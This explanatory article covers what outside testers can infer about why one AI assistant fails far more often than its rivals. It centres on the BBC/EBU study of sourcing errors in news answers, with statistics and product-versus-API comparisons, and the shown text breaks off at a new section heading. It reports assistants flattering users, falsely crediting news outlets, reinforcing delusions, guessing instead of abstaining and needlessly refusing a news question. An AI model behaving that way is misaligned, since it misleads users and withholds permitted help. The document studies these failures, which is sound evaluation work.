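# What outsiders can infer when one AI system fails far more often than its rivals

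## Deployed AI systems and what an outsider can see

In 2025 journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded four AI assistants' answers to news questions. They found significant sourcing problems in 72% of the answers from Google's Gemini, 24% of those from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 15% of those from each of Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU).

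A *failure type* is one specific, countable way of going wrong, such as missing or misleading sourcing. A *vendor gap* is the difference between two vendors' systems in the rate of one failure type on the same questions. For sourcing, the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT was 48 percentage points. Most people who ask what Google does differently to explain such a wide gap work outside the company. They have *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the training data, the internal logs or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

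Outsiders are also testing more than a model. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily et al., 2026), an audit of the citations in AI answers about mental health, points out that users encounter products, each a model with search and citation features built around it. The *deployed system* is everything the user interacts with, including hidden instructions, filters, routing and the interface. Each part of that system, and each stage of the model's training, is a *layer* where the cause of a failure may lie.

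### One question, from the text box to the links

One of the broadcasters' questions was how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Death tolls change for weeks after a disaster, so an assistant that relies on memory will have an old figure or none.

A deployed system may first choose which model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller "mini" versions took over. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model. Such arrangements do not last long. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users to its reasoning model, a change that Wired found in the release notes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults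 Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August 2026 that free users would get GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's help page, people who are not logged in cannot use Sol at all. Researchers often log out to keep their own history from affecting the answers, and tests run that way cannot cover Sol.

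An outsider sees only a product name and sometimes a model name, not the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the weights) that produced a given answer. The broadcasters could list a default model for ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini (2.5 Flash), but for Copilot and Perplexity they could record only that the free product offered no choice of model.

The vendor puts a *system prompt* in front of the user's question. These instructions, which the user usually never sees, may cover tone, when to search, how to cite and what to decline. Copies of these prompts circulate online. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used such copies in their tests and warn that they may be incomplete or out of date. The platform can also add the user's saved preferences and past conversations. An outsider can switch those off and start from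 a clean browser, but cannot rule out that the platform reads subtler signals, such as the browser's technical fingerprint.

Next, the system may search for outside documents for the model to use in its answer, a step called *retrieval*. The vendor determines whether search is available and, through instructions or training, when it runs. The outsider may see a notice that a search took place, or a row of links. If an answer has no links, the model may have written it from memory, or the product may have fetched pages without showing them. The model's own account doesn't settle which happened, because it is also generated text. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini whether Türkiye is in the EU, the answer gave no source and added that such a well-known fact did not need one. Nobody outside Google can check that remark against a log. Outsiders also can't always turn search off. Wang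 and colleagues could do so in ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but in Gemini they could only ask the model not to use it.

If the search runs, the system sends out one or more queries, receives a list of pages and passes some of their text to the model. Here the vendor chooses the index, the ranking, the publishers it will draw on and the amount of text to pass along. The outsider sees, at most, the pages that the final answer cites, and neither the queries nor the pages that the system fetched and dropped. Publishers do hold one lever. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites, and they lifted those blocks before the test, which took away the simplest explanation for missing links. (An index built earlier could still have lacked their pages.)

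Then the model writes its answer, one word or piece of a word at a time. What it writes depends on two stages of training. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It picks up language, many facts and the usual form of things like citations, so it can produce a well-formed citation whether or not the cited page exists. Pre-training gives it no information beyond what those documents contain. In *post-training*, the vendor shows the model examples of good answers, then has it produce its own, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check.

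Post-training shapes much of how an assistant behaves, including whether it declines to answer, agrees with the user, calls the search tool or attaches a link. The scoring rule used in training can matter a good deal. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", training rewards guessing, since some guesses turn out right. Vendors choose the training examples, the raters and the scoring rule, while outsiders see only the finished text.

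Filters may block the model's answer, or block the question before it reaches the model. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a small-town doctor was accused of abusing patients, and Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits. BBC/EBU suggest that the subject of abuse may have triggered a guardrail. That is possible, but a model taught during post-training to decline such questions could give the same reply without a filter.

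Last, the interface lays out the text and the links, and even this step can create a gap between vendors. Nguyen and colleagues put the same mental health questions to three free products in the summer of 2026. They found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of those from Google's AI Overview and 0.3% of Perplexity's. On the English questions, a typical answer from each product had about 10 to 12 citations, but the number varied widely among ChatGPT's answers and hardly at all among Perplexity's. They think this is probably because Perplexity shows a fixed number of source cards, while ChatGPT places links inside its running text. If they are right, the difference is weak evidence of how carefully either model reads its sources.

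### How far black-box access reaches

Wang and colleagues divide this path into nine layers and describe what an outsider can do about each. A tester can keep the wording of the question, the visible personal settings and most tools the same from one test to the next. A tester can also try substitutes for the hidden instructions and for the settings that govern randomness and reasoning time. This is done through the API, which gives developers access to a model, usually without the consumer product's own instructions and features. Outsiders have no access to the exact weights or to the systems that schedule and serve requests. They have only partial control over routing, because a tester who keeps the subscription and the network constant may still be placed in an experiment that the vendor is running on some of its users.

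Even the number of layers can look different from inside and outside a system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service that looks like one part from outside but consists of a model, a set of filters, review queues and customer-specific adjustments. They sort the parts of a system by what they do: add information, change the model's behaviour, bring in the user's own data, restrict, or present. System prompts and post-training fall in the same group because both change behaviour. When an assistant starts answering differently, Wang and colleagues note, researchers who cannot intervene on single layers cannot tell a new checkpoint from rewritten instructions. The fault may also lie in a combination of parts, which Neumann and Singh compare to a blended soup that tastes off although no one ingredient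 is to blame.

### Ways for an answer to fail

Four types of failure recur in outside tests. The first is *missing or false sources*. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked Gemini how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini repeatedly credited its answer to CBC News, but none of its five links went to CBC.

Another error is a *wrong answer in place of abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity reported finding nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Anyone who counts such errors also has to count abstentions, because otherwise a system that declines every question will score best.

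*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Wang and colleagues measured it with posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Each post has a second version that reverses who was at fault, so a model that sides with the writer in both versions is siding with whoever asks.

*Needless refusal*, as in the Frosta case, can make up at most a small part of the broadcasters' data, because assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. The BBC/EBU companion toolkit, a catalogue of errors in news answers, also lists finer categories, such as an over-confident tone.

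These labels describe outputs, and two of them can apply to the same output. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, saw Gemini credit Yle without a link and thought it "overly eager to please". An evaluator could label this a missing source or sycophancy, and that choice influences whether they first look for the cause in the citation software or in post-training.

### Layer, mechanism and intent

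An outsider who tries to explain a gap in failure rates may be making a claim about layer, mechanism or intent. The *layer* is where the cause lies. The *mechanism* is how that layer produces the failure, step by step. A claim about *intent* is that the vendor chose the failure, or chose something else knowing that the failure would follow.

BBC/EBU offer guesses about a layer, a mechanism and intent, all properly hedged. They suggest that a guardrail, one layer of the system, was behind Copilot's refusal. They also propose a mechanism for Gemini's false credits. The broadcasters had begun their questions with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The guess about intent concerns ChatGPT. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. Radio-Canada's parent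 company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and BBC/EBU say that the lawsuit may explain the pattern.

To support a claim about one layer, an outsider has to vary that layer, hold the others fixed and measure whether the failure rate changes. Identifying the mechanism takes more evidence, because one layer can fail in several ways. If the opening request causes the false credits, dropping it should make them rarer, but the broadcasters generally used it and so had no comparison to show this. Even a clear drop would leave open whether the model wrote "according to CBC News" with no CBC page available to it, or had the page but the link was lost before the answer was displayed.

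Outputs look the same whether a vendor planned a failure, accepted it in exchange for speed or never noticed it, so proof of intent has to come from documents, statements or people. The lawsuit theory proposes a motive that the evidence doesn't establish. On the English questions in the mental health audit, Wikipedia supplied 6.1% of ChatGPT's citations and at most 0.5% of either rival's. That is far below 58%, and the questions were of a different kind, but it suggests that ChatGPT favours Wikipedia even where no broadcaster's lawsuit is involved.

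Each claim in the ordering is less certain than the one before because it depends on the earlier claims being true. Suppose an investigator is 80% confident that a failure comes from search, 50% confident of a particular mechanism if it does, and 30% confident that the vendor chose the outcome if that mechanism is right. The investigator should then be only 12% confident (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3) that all three claims are true. A leaked memo could establish intent directly, but the investigator would then no longer be relying on black-box access.

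### Why the same questions, and what they leave open

Comparing vendors on identical questions holds difficulty fixed, which matters because difficulty can change failure rates a lot. Excluding sourcing, BBC/EBU found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Suppose two identical assistants failed at exactly those rates, but one got four trade-war questions for every World Cup question and the other got the reverse. Their overall failure rates would be 40.2% and 16.8%, a gap of 23 points due entirely to the choice of questions.

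Even when testers ask every system the same questions, nearly everything else can vary. Moving from ChatGPT to Gemini changes the model, the system prompt, the search index, the filters and the layout, so the comparison can show that something differs but not which part. Subscription plans also matter, and Wang and colleagues declined to rank vendors because their accounts were on different plans. The date matters too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases. The shared wording may also suit one system worse than another, as may have happened with Gemini and the broadcasters' opening request.

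An investigator first confirms that the gap is real, since a difference that comes from chance or the scoring rules has no cause inside the product. Next, the investigator separates the model from the product around it, which takes fairly little effort and can rule out several layers at once. Search comes next because it leaves visible traces in the links. Post-training leaves no such traces of its own, and an outsider can make a case for it only once the more accessible layers look unlikely. The investigator then states a conclusion only as strong as the tests support, which may be no more than the name of a layer.

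## Checking that the gap is real and what it counts

The 72% for Gemini comes from a large test, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear what the figure counts, because it combines several kinds of sourcing errors, and the wording of the test may have encouraged one of them.

### How the broadcasters ran the test

The 22 broadcasters work in 18 countries and 14 languages. They shared 30 "core" questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" BBC/EBU took the questions from real audience searches and narrowed a longer list to those that the most broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have something to cite. BBC/EBU did not select questions for difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

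Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, staff at each broadcaster put every question to the free versions of the four assistants, in a new chat each time. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions and four used English. Yle tested in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets of questions and a possible 2,760 answers. The staff saved each answer's text and links, and 271 journalists then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

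The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, direct quotes, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorializing (adding a slant absent from the source) and context. The options for each were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, that meant it could mislead a reader.

BBC/EBU left out refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to rate. That left 2,709 answers, with these ratings for sourcing:

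| Assistant | Answers rated | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 483 (72%) | 86 | 102 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 160 (24%) | 234 | 269 | 15 |
| Copilot | 675 | 104 (15%) | 154 | 402 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 681 | 101 (15%) | 199 | 371 | 10 |

The 51 missing answers can't explain the gap. If all 15 of Gemini's had been flawless and all 12 of ChatGPT's had failed, the rates would still be 70% and 25%. (In a test of abstention, leaving out refusals would matter much more.)

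The gap is also specific to sourcing. On general factual accuracy, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant issues of the four assistants, 14% against 20% for ChatGPT. This is evidence against Gemini being the weakest model overall, or the journalists judging it harshly on every measure.

### How much chance could explain

Even if two assistants had the same true failure rate, a test would rarely give them identical scores. The usual allowance for this is a *95% confidence interval*, a range around the measured gap. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true gap. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ answers, the range extends on either side of the measured gap by

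1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The 95% margin of error for the difference between Gemini (483 of 675) and ChatGPT (160 of 678) is 4.7 percentage points. The measured gap is 48 points, so the interval runs from about 43 to 53.

That interval is too narrow because the formula treats every answer as independent. Gemini's 675 answers cover only 30 questions, with 22 or 23 answers to each. If Gemini leaves out links when a German broadcaster asks whether Türkiye is in the EU, it may well do the same when a Dutch one asks. Answers that tend to fail together are *clustered*, and they contain less information than the same number of independent answers.

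To correct for this, statisticians multiply the variance (the quantity under the square root) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, knowing that one answer failed doesn't help predict the other answers to that question. If ρ is 1, they all pass or fail together. An outsider can't calculate ρ from the published totals and has to assume a value. With ρ = 0.1 and m = 22.5, the multiplier is 1 + 21.5 × 0.1 = 3.15. The margin grows by a factor of √3.15, or about 1.77, from 4.7 points to 8.3. The 675 answers give about as much precision as 214 independent ones.

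Answers from one broadcaster may cluster too, because they share a language, a website and a group of raters. Assuming ρ = 0.1 for the 23 sets as well raises the margin to about 11 points. Even if all the answers to a question passed or failed together, leaving only 30 independent observations per assistant, the margin would be 22 points, still less than half the gap. These margins are probably too wide, because both assistants faced the same questions, and subtracting one rate from the other cancels out some of the shared difficulty.

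Smaller gaps in the same table are much less certain. ChatGPT's rate is 8.2 points higher than Copilot's, and the simple margin for that difference is 4.2 points. Allowing for clustering by question raises the margin to 7.5 points, and also allowing for clustering by broadcaster raises it to about 10, which is more than the difference itself. More data is needed before trying to explain why ChatGPT did worse than Copilot.

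### The worst of 24 results

People tend to investigate the gaps that stand out, and a result chosen for being extreme is usually due partly to chance. BBC/EBU rated four assistants on six criteria, which gives 24 failure rates, and Gemini's rate for sourcing was the highest.

The more results there are to choose from, the more chance can inflate the largest gap. Suppose the four assistants were equally good on every criterion, and a tester compared each one with the rest on each criterion. Suppose also that each comparison had a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 4.2 points, as the 8.3-point margin implies. The largest of 24 such comparisons would then show a gap of about 8 points on average, which is roughly the difference between ChatGPT and Copilot.

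One remedy is to require stronger evidence for a result that was picked from many. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 24 comparisons, the 1.96 in the formula becomes about 3.08 and the margin grows from 8.3 points to 13, which is still far below Gemini's 48.

A better remedy is fresh data, since luck doesn't carry over from one test to the next. The BBC had run an earlier study on its own, with answers from December 2024, and Gemini had the highest rate of sourcing problems in that one too. That study tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in their Enterprise or Pro versions but Gemini in its standard version, so the type of subscription could have caused the gap. The 2025 study used the free versions of all four assistants, and Gemini was still far behind.

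However, new data doesn't remove a flaw that both tests share. The earlier study also began its questions with a request for the broadcaster's own sources.

### Missing links and false credits

For sourcing, the journalists judged whether the sources in an answer supported its claims. BBC/EBU then counted any answer without a direct link, meaning a link to a specific page, as having a significant sourcing problem, whatever else it contained. This was sensible because readers can't check an answer that doesn't link to its sources. But the rule puts an accurate answer with no links in the same category as an answer that credits CBC with something CBC never published.

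An unsigned opinion piece, Startbase's *"AI lies!"* (2025), objects to this. It argues that free assistants don't always search the web, because searching costs money, and that a model answering from memory cannot know which page taught it a fact. As a defence of Gemini this falls short, since the other three assistants were free as well and mostly did supply links. It does contain a fair point about counting, though. A missing link may come from a decision not to search, and a link that fails to support its claim must come from something else. (Search logs of Gemini answers without citations help with the first of these.)

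The published figures let us roughly separate the two. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. This figure appears to cover the same answers as the 72%, because BBC/EBU say their statistics cover the core questions unless they indicate otherwise, and they indicate nothing different for the 42%. If so, about 284 of Gemini's 675 answers had no link, and all 284 failed under the rule. That leaves 199 failures among the 391 answers with links, or 51%. Some broadcasters also asked optional questions on local news. If the 42% included those, the rate for core answers with links would be between 46% and 57%.

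ChatGPT's failure rate among answers with links cannot be higher than its overall 24%, because removing the answers without links, which failed automatically, can only lower it. Gemini's failure rate among answers with links was therefore at least 27 points higher than ChatGPT's, with a margin of error of about 9 points after accounting for clustering by question. Missing links explain a good part of the 48-point overall gap, but Gemini also did much worse than ChatGPT when it supplied links.

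Comparing only the answers with links could exaggerate the gap. Gemini may have left links out mainly when a fact was well known, as it did when NOS asked about Türkiye. Its remaining answers would then be to harder questions than ChatGPT's, which would account for some of the 27-point gap. A tester with the individual answers could check this by comparing the two assistants question by question.

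Gemini's most distinctive failure was crediting a news organisation without linking to it, or while linking to another source. Journalists noted incorrect or unverifiable credits of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and at most 4% of any rival's. In one example from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), Gemini told the German broadcaster DW in which months DW had reported on particular tariffs, but cited the American network CBS as the source.

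If the journalists rated every doubtful credit as a significant problem, and the base is again the same, the 54% of answers with doubtful credits and the 42% with no links must both fall within the 72%. At least 54 + 42 − 72 = 24% of Gemini's answers then had both faults, a doubtful credit in words and no link. Between 12% and 30% combined a doubtful credit with links to other pages, and the upper end of that range would cover every failure among the answers with links. So Gemini may have had only two sourcing problems of any size, missing links and doubtful credits, and otherwise been about as good at sourcing as its rivals, but the totals don't show whether this is true.

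The size of the gap also depends on how serious a fault must be to count. Counting "some issues" along with "significant issues" gives 84% for Gemini and 58% for ChatGPT. The gap shrinks from 48 points to 26, and Gemini fails about one and a half times as often as ChatGPT instead of three times, because ChatGPT had many lesser faults that the headline figure leaves out. Both thresholds are reasonable, but "three times as often" holds only when significant issues alone are counted.

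Even "has a link" needs a definition. The EBU and BBC note that links are easy to detect because the saved text will contain "http". But an automatic check would pass one Copilot answer for the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that linked to a page of Bing search results, although the EBU and BBC list links to search pages as a sourcing failure. Testers may also miss links behind a button when they copy an answer's text, and the answer will then wrongly count as a failure.

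The best way to look for causes is to give each failure type its own column. The toolkit already has separate categories for an answer with no sources, a source that does not support the claim, and a credit that nobody can verify. One answer can fall into several of them. A gap between vendors in the first category may be unrelated to a gap in the third.

### "Use NPR sources where possible"

The broadcasters wanted to see how assistants treat their journalism, so they opened the questions with a request of this kind, which made assistants more likely to use it. They did not mark an assistant down for using other outlets.

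If BBC/EBU are right to suspect that the request prompted Gemini's false credits, the 54% measures how Gemini handles a request for a named publisher. Presumably few people begin their questions that way, so the figure could be much lower in ordinary use. Including such a request also fits poorly with the study's other aim of reproducing a typical user's experience.

The request could also have affected the search itself. RTBF asked for "rtbf.be sources", and the Bing page in the Copilot answer was a search restricted to rtbf.be, so in that case the request seems to have influenced the search terms. An assistant that searches only one broadcaster's site may find little or nothing, and may then answer with no link. If that happened, even the missing links would be partly due to the wording. The wording also differed between countries, since other broadcasters used a plain name such as "NPR"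 or a longer phrase (Radio-Canada listed two of its news services).

In July 2025, Vogler, Udris and colleagues put 84 news questions in German and French to ChatGPT and Perplexity, deliberately without asking for sources (*Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, 2025). Every answer came with sources, so those two assistants evidently didn't need prompting to supply links, at least on Swiss and international news. The study did not include Gemini, so it can't show whether Gemini's missing links depend on whether the user asks for sources.

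A rerun could test this by putting each of 30 current news questions to each of the four assistants five times with the request and five times without it. That gives 150 answers per assistant for each version. The tester would mix the two versions in random order over the same days and use the same kind of account throughout. Raters would record separately whether an answer has a link, whether the links support the claims, and whether the answer credits an outlet that it doesn't link to.

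If the request causes the false credits, Gemini's rate should drop steeply without it, while its rivals' rates, already 4% or less, could not fall much. With 150 answers per version, and the same assumption about clustering as before, the test would usually detect a fall of 20 points but could easily miss one of 5. The result for missing links would be more informative. If Gemini still omitted links in about 42% of its answers without the request, the cause would have to lie somewhere in the product rather than in the wording. If the figure fell to a few per cent, most of the apparent general weakness in citing would be a reaction to one kind of instruction.

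A third version with a general request, such as "Please link to your sources", would help to interpret a fall. It would separate the effect of asking for any sources from the effect of asking for NPR in particular.

The tester has to run all the versions again, because a new run without the request can't be reliably compared with the 2025 results. The models have changed since then, and the broadcasters restored their blocks on AI companies after the test, so the assistants may no longer be able to reach the same pages.

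### A smaller gap at the BBC

The BBC's share of the data suggests that missing links are the part of the gap that varies most. In that share, 47% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 10 to 15% for the other systems. That is a gap of 32 to 37 points, compared with 48 to 57 across all broadcasters.

The BBC rated only 237 answers, or about 59 per assistant, including some to its own local questions. The margin of error on Gemini's 47% is therefore about 13 points. But 72% is well outside that margin, so Gemini probably did better for the BBC than for most of the others.

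The likely reason is that only one of the BBC's 237 answers lacked a direct link. Almost all of Gemini's failures there must have been in answers with links, at a rate of about 47%, which is close to the 51% calculated above for all the broadcasters. The simplest reading is that Gemini failed on about half of its answers with links wherever it was tested, and that missing links accounted for the rest of its failures in other countries, though two rough estimates can agree by accident.

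Language may explain why the BBC's results differ from those of the other broadcasters. Across all four assistants, answers in English lacked links less often than answers in other languages. BBC/EBU suggest that English dominates the training data, so assistants find and display English pages more readily. The study can't test this, because the broadcasters also differ in their websites, online presence and raters. Someone who tested only in English would have found a smaller gap and very few missing links, and would probably have looked for the cause in a different layer.

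The BBC figures also show that a failure rate can stay stable while the kinds of failure change. In the first BBC study, 25 answers had no direct link, most of them from Gemini, compared with one answer in the second. Yet Gemini's overall rate of sourcing problems stayed at roughly 47%. Either other sourcing failures grew more common as missing links became rare, or the two studies counted somewhat differently. The second explanation is possible because BBC/EBU acknowledge small differences in method and definitions.

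### Raters, repeated runs and dates

Across all four assistants, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one broadcaster to 51% at another. With 23 sets of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 16 points between the highest and lowest, so most of the 37-point gap must have other causes. Some broadcasters' journalists may have been stricter, and the assistants may have worked less well in some languages.

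Each broadcaster rated all four assistants, so strict raters do not by themselves create a gap between vendors. Careless raters tend to shrink the gap. If raters wrongly fail 10% of good answers and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones, every measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a measured gap of 48 points would correspond to a true gap of 60.

Rating errors that fall more heavily on one assistant are more worrying. Raters may still recognise an assistant with its name removed, because Copilot's answers are short and Perplexity's come with long lists of links. The raters also worked for the organisations that Gemini was falsely crediting. A journalist at Yle may judge an unlinked "according to Yle" more harshly than an outsider would, and Gemini gave such attributions far more often than the others. The automatic rule for missing links limits this bias, since seeing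 that a link is absent takes no judgement.

BBC/EBU briefed the journalists with worked examples, and project teams at each broadcaster checked every significant issue for evidence. Those checks would catch a failure a rater had imagined, but they were less suited to finding one a rater had overlooked. The published results include no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. A tester could produce one with little extra work by having a second rater from a different organisation assess 100 randomly chosen answers.

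An assistant can answer the same question differently each time, and the broadcasters' method called for running each prompt only once. Vogler and colleagues repeated each of their questions twice in each language with ChatGPT and five times with Perplexity. Repetition narrows the margin of error and can also show whether a failure depends on the question. If Gemini supplied links in 58% of its answers at random, five answers to the same question would all have links or all lack them only about 8% of the time. If most questions gave five matching answers, whether links appear would depend on something about the question, and the tester could look for what those questions have in common. Repeated runs would also let the tester measure the correlation instead of assuming it is 0.1.

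Repeating a question on different days tests whether the product is changing. Full Fact did this over ten weeks with 22 questions about British public life. The chatbots mostly gave reliable answers, but some presented outdated information as current, and at one point one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. A tester who asked only on that day would have got a badly misleading picture.

Over longer periods, companies replace the systems themselves. By 16 October 2025, a few days before the broadcasters published their results, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while Gemini's default was still 2.5 Flash. So the published gap compared a current Google model with an OpenAI model that free users no longer got by default. In the BBC's data, Copilot's rate of sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% in six months, although the switch from the Pro version to the free one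 makes the drop hard to interpret.

In October 2025 the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No second international round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU event in Geneva in July 2026, still relies on the 2025 results. It gives a combined rate of sourcing problems of 31% for the four assistants, which would have been 18% without Gemini.

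Google does not seem to have explained its result in public. Reuters asked the companies for comment when it reported the findings in *Top Chatbots Found to Misrepresent News* (2025), but it could quote only an earlier Google statement that Gemini welcomes feedback. Anyone who wants to know whether the gap still exists will have to run the test again.

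## Separating the model from the product around it

BBC/EBU tested only consumer products. A rerun could also send the same questions to each vendor's API, bypassing most of the product. If Gemini did as badly through the API as in the app, its sourcing problems would more likely come from the model. If it did about as well as its rivals through the API, the problems would more likely come from what Google has built around the model.

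### Measuring the gap twice

Suppose two vendors' assistants give false answers at these rates:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| API | 12% | 9% | 3 points |

If each vendor's product and API run the same model, 27 points of the 30-point gap between A and B come from the products. A's product adds 28 points to the failure rate of its API and B's adds 1, a difference of 27.

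The figure of 27 depends on four measured rates, each with its own error. If each rate comes from 300 questions, the figure's margin of error is about 8 points, and clustering would widen it. A tester could be confident that most of this gap arises in the product, but a result of 5 points would be very weak evidence of a product effect.

If the API rates had been 38% and 11%, the products would account for only 3 of the 30 points. The rest would come from the models, or from something a vendor applies to both its API and its product, such as a filter.

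Even a gap that arises in the product may depend partly on the model. For example, both vendors might tell their models to always give a helpful answer, but only A's model might respond by guessing. The instruction would then trigger the failure, but A's post-training would explain why only A's model fails. A tester can check this through the API by giving each model the other vendor's instructions.

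The comparison works best for failures that don't depend on search, such as sycophancy or needless refusal. Without a search tool, a model has no pages to link to, so every vendor's API would fail a sourcing test. Testers can switch on the API's search tool, but it may not work like the one in the product, and the two often cite different pages.

### Seven chatbots and their APIs

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the product with the API for two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, which are sets of questions with agreed answers. Six covered general knowledge and reasoning, cut to the 858 most informative questions. The other three covered social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy, with the last using the forum posts about quarrels. They asked each question five times through each route.

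Most of the work went into keeping everything else equal. Software typed the questions into the chatbots' web pages. It waited until every browser window and API connection was ready, then submitted the same question to all of them within seconds so that an update between two runs could not create a difference. All requests came from one network, and all accounts at a given vendor had the same plan. The researchers turned off memory and personalisation, removed formatting from the answers and used the same program to mark both sets. They checked 1,280 of the program's readings by hand and agreed with 98.7%.

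Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the products, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the products.

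A typical difference of 3.4 points could not produce a vendor gap of 30 or 48. But some differences were much larger than average. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. A few differences went the other way. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, did 2.5 points better on the bias test in ChatGPT.

The largest difference was in sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer in both versions of a quarrel in 27% of cases through the API and 56% in the Claude product. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 23% and 34%. The gap between the two models was about 4 points through the API and 22 points in the product, so roughly 18 of those 22 points arose in the product. This is a real case of the pattern in the invented example, but the exact size is uncertain because there were only 100 pairs of posts.

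Haiku and Sonnet are both Anthropic models, and the accounts used to test them were on the same plan. The plans and the number of accounts differed between vendors (five ChatGPT Enterprise, three Claude Pro and three Google AI Pro), so Wang and colleagues compare each product only with its own API.

The study also can't show whether a product declines to answer more or less often than its API, because the accuracy figures for specialist knowledge leave out declined questions.

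### A product that hides a gap between models

A product can also make two models look more alike than they are. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with OpenAI's API in long conversations about conspiracies, pseudo-science and experiences that suggested mania or psychosis. An AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be drawn into delusional ideas. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both ChatGPT and the API, running 14 conversations of 20 turns each for every combination, 56 in total.

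Two research assistants looked for eight behaviours in every reply, including flattery, reinforcing a delusion and referring the user to outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and a behaviour's score is its average total strength per turn. These were the scores for referring the user to help:

| Model | ChatGPT | API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

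GPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, with scores of 0.81 and 0.02. The ratio is very imprecise because the API score is close to zero and each score comes from 14 conversations. Still, the confidence interval for the ChatGPT score runs from about 0.1 to 1.5, well above 0.02. GPT-5 referred users less often in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 1.0, so it could be due to chance.

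A tester who used only the API would have found that GPT-5 referred users to help 75 times as often as GPT-4o, but in ChatGPT the two models did so at almost the same rate. The gap in harmful behaviour also shrank in ChatGPT, though by less. GPT-4o's combined score for the four negative behaviours was 10.8 higher than GPT-5's through the API and 5.1 higher in ChatGPT.

Routing is one possible cause. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that this router was active in the API. Some of the referrals credited to GPT-4o may therefore have come from another model. But the timing of the referrals suggests routing isn't the whole explanation. In the GPT-4o conversations, they peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, whereas a router that responded to growing distress would probably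 have produced more later.

A model isn't reliably safer in a consumer product than through its API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires and reports lower hostility through the API. It notes that one might have expected the opposite, because a consumer product could have stronger safety restrictions. A tester has to measure which version is safer for each model and failure type.

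### Whether the product and the API share a model

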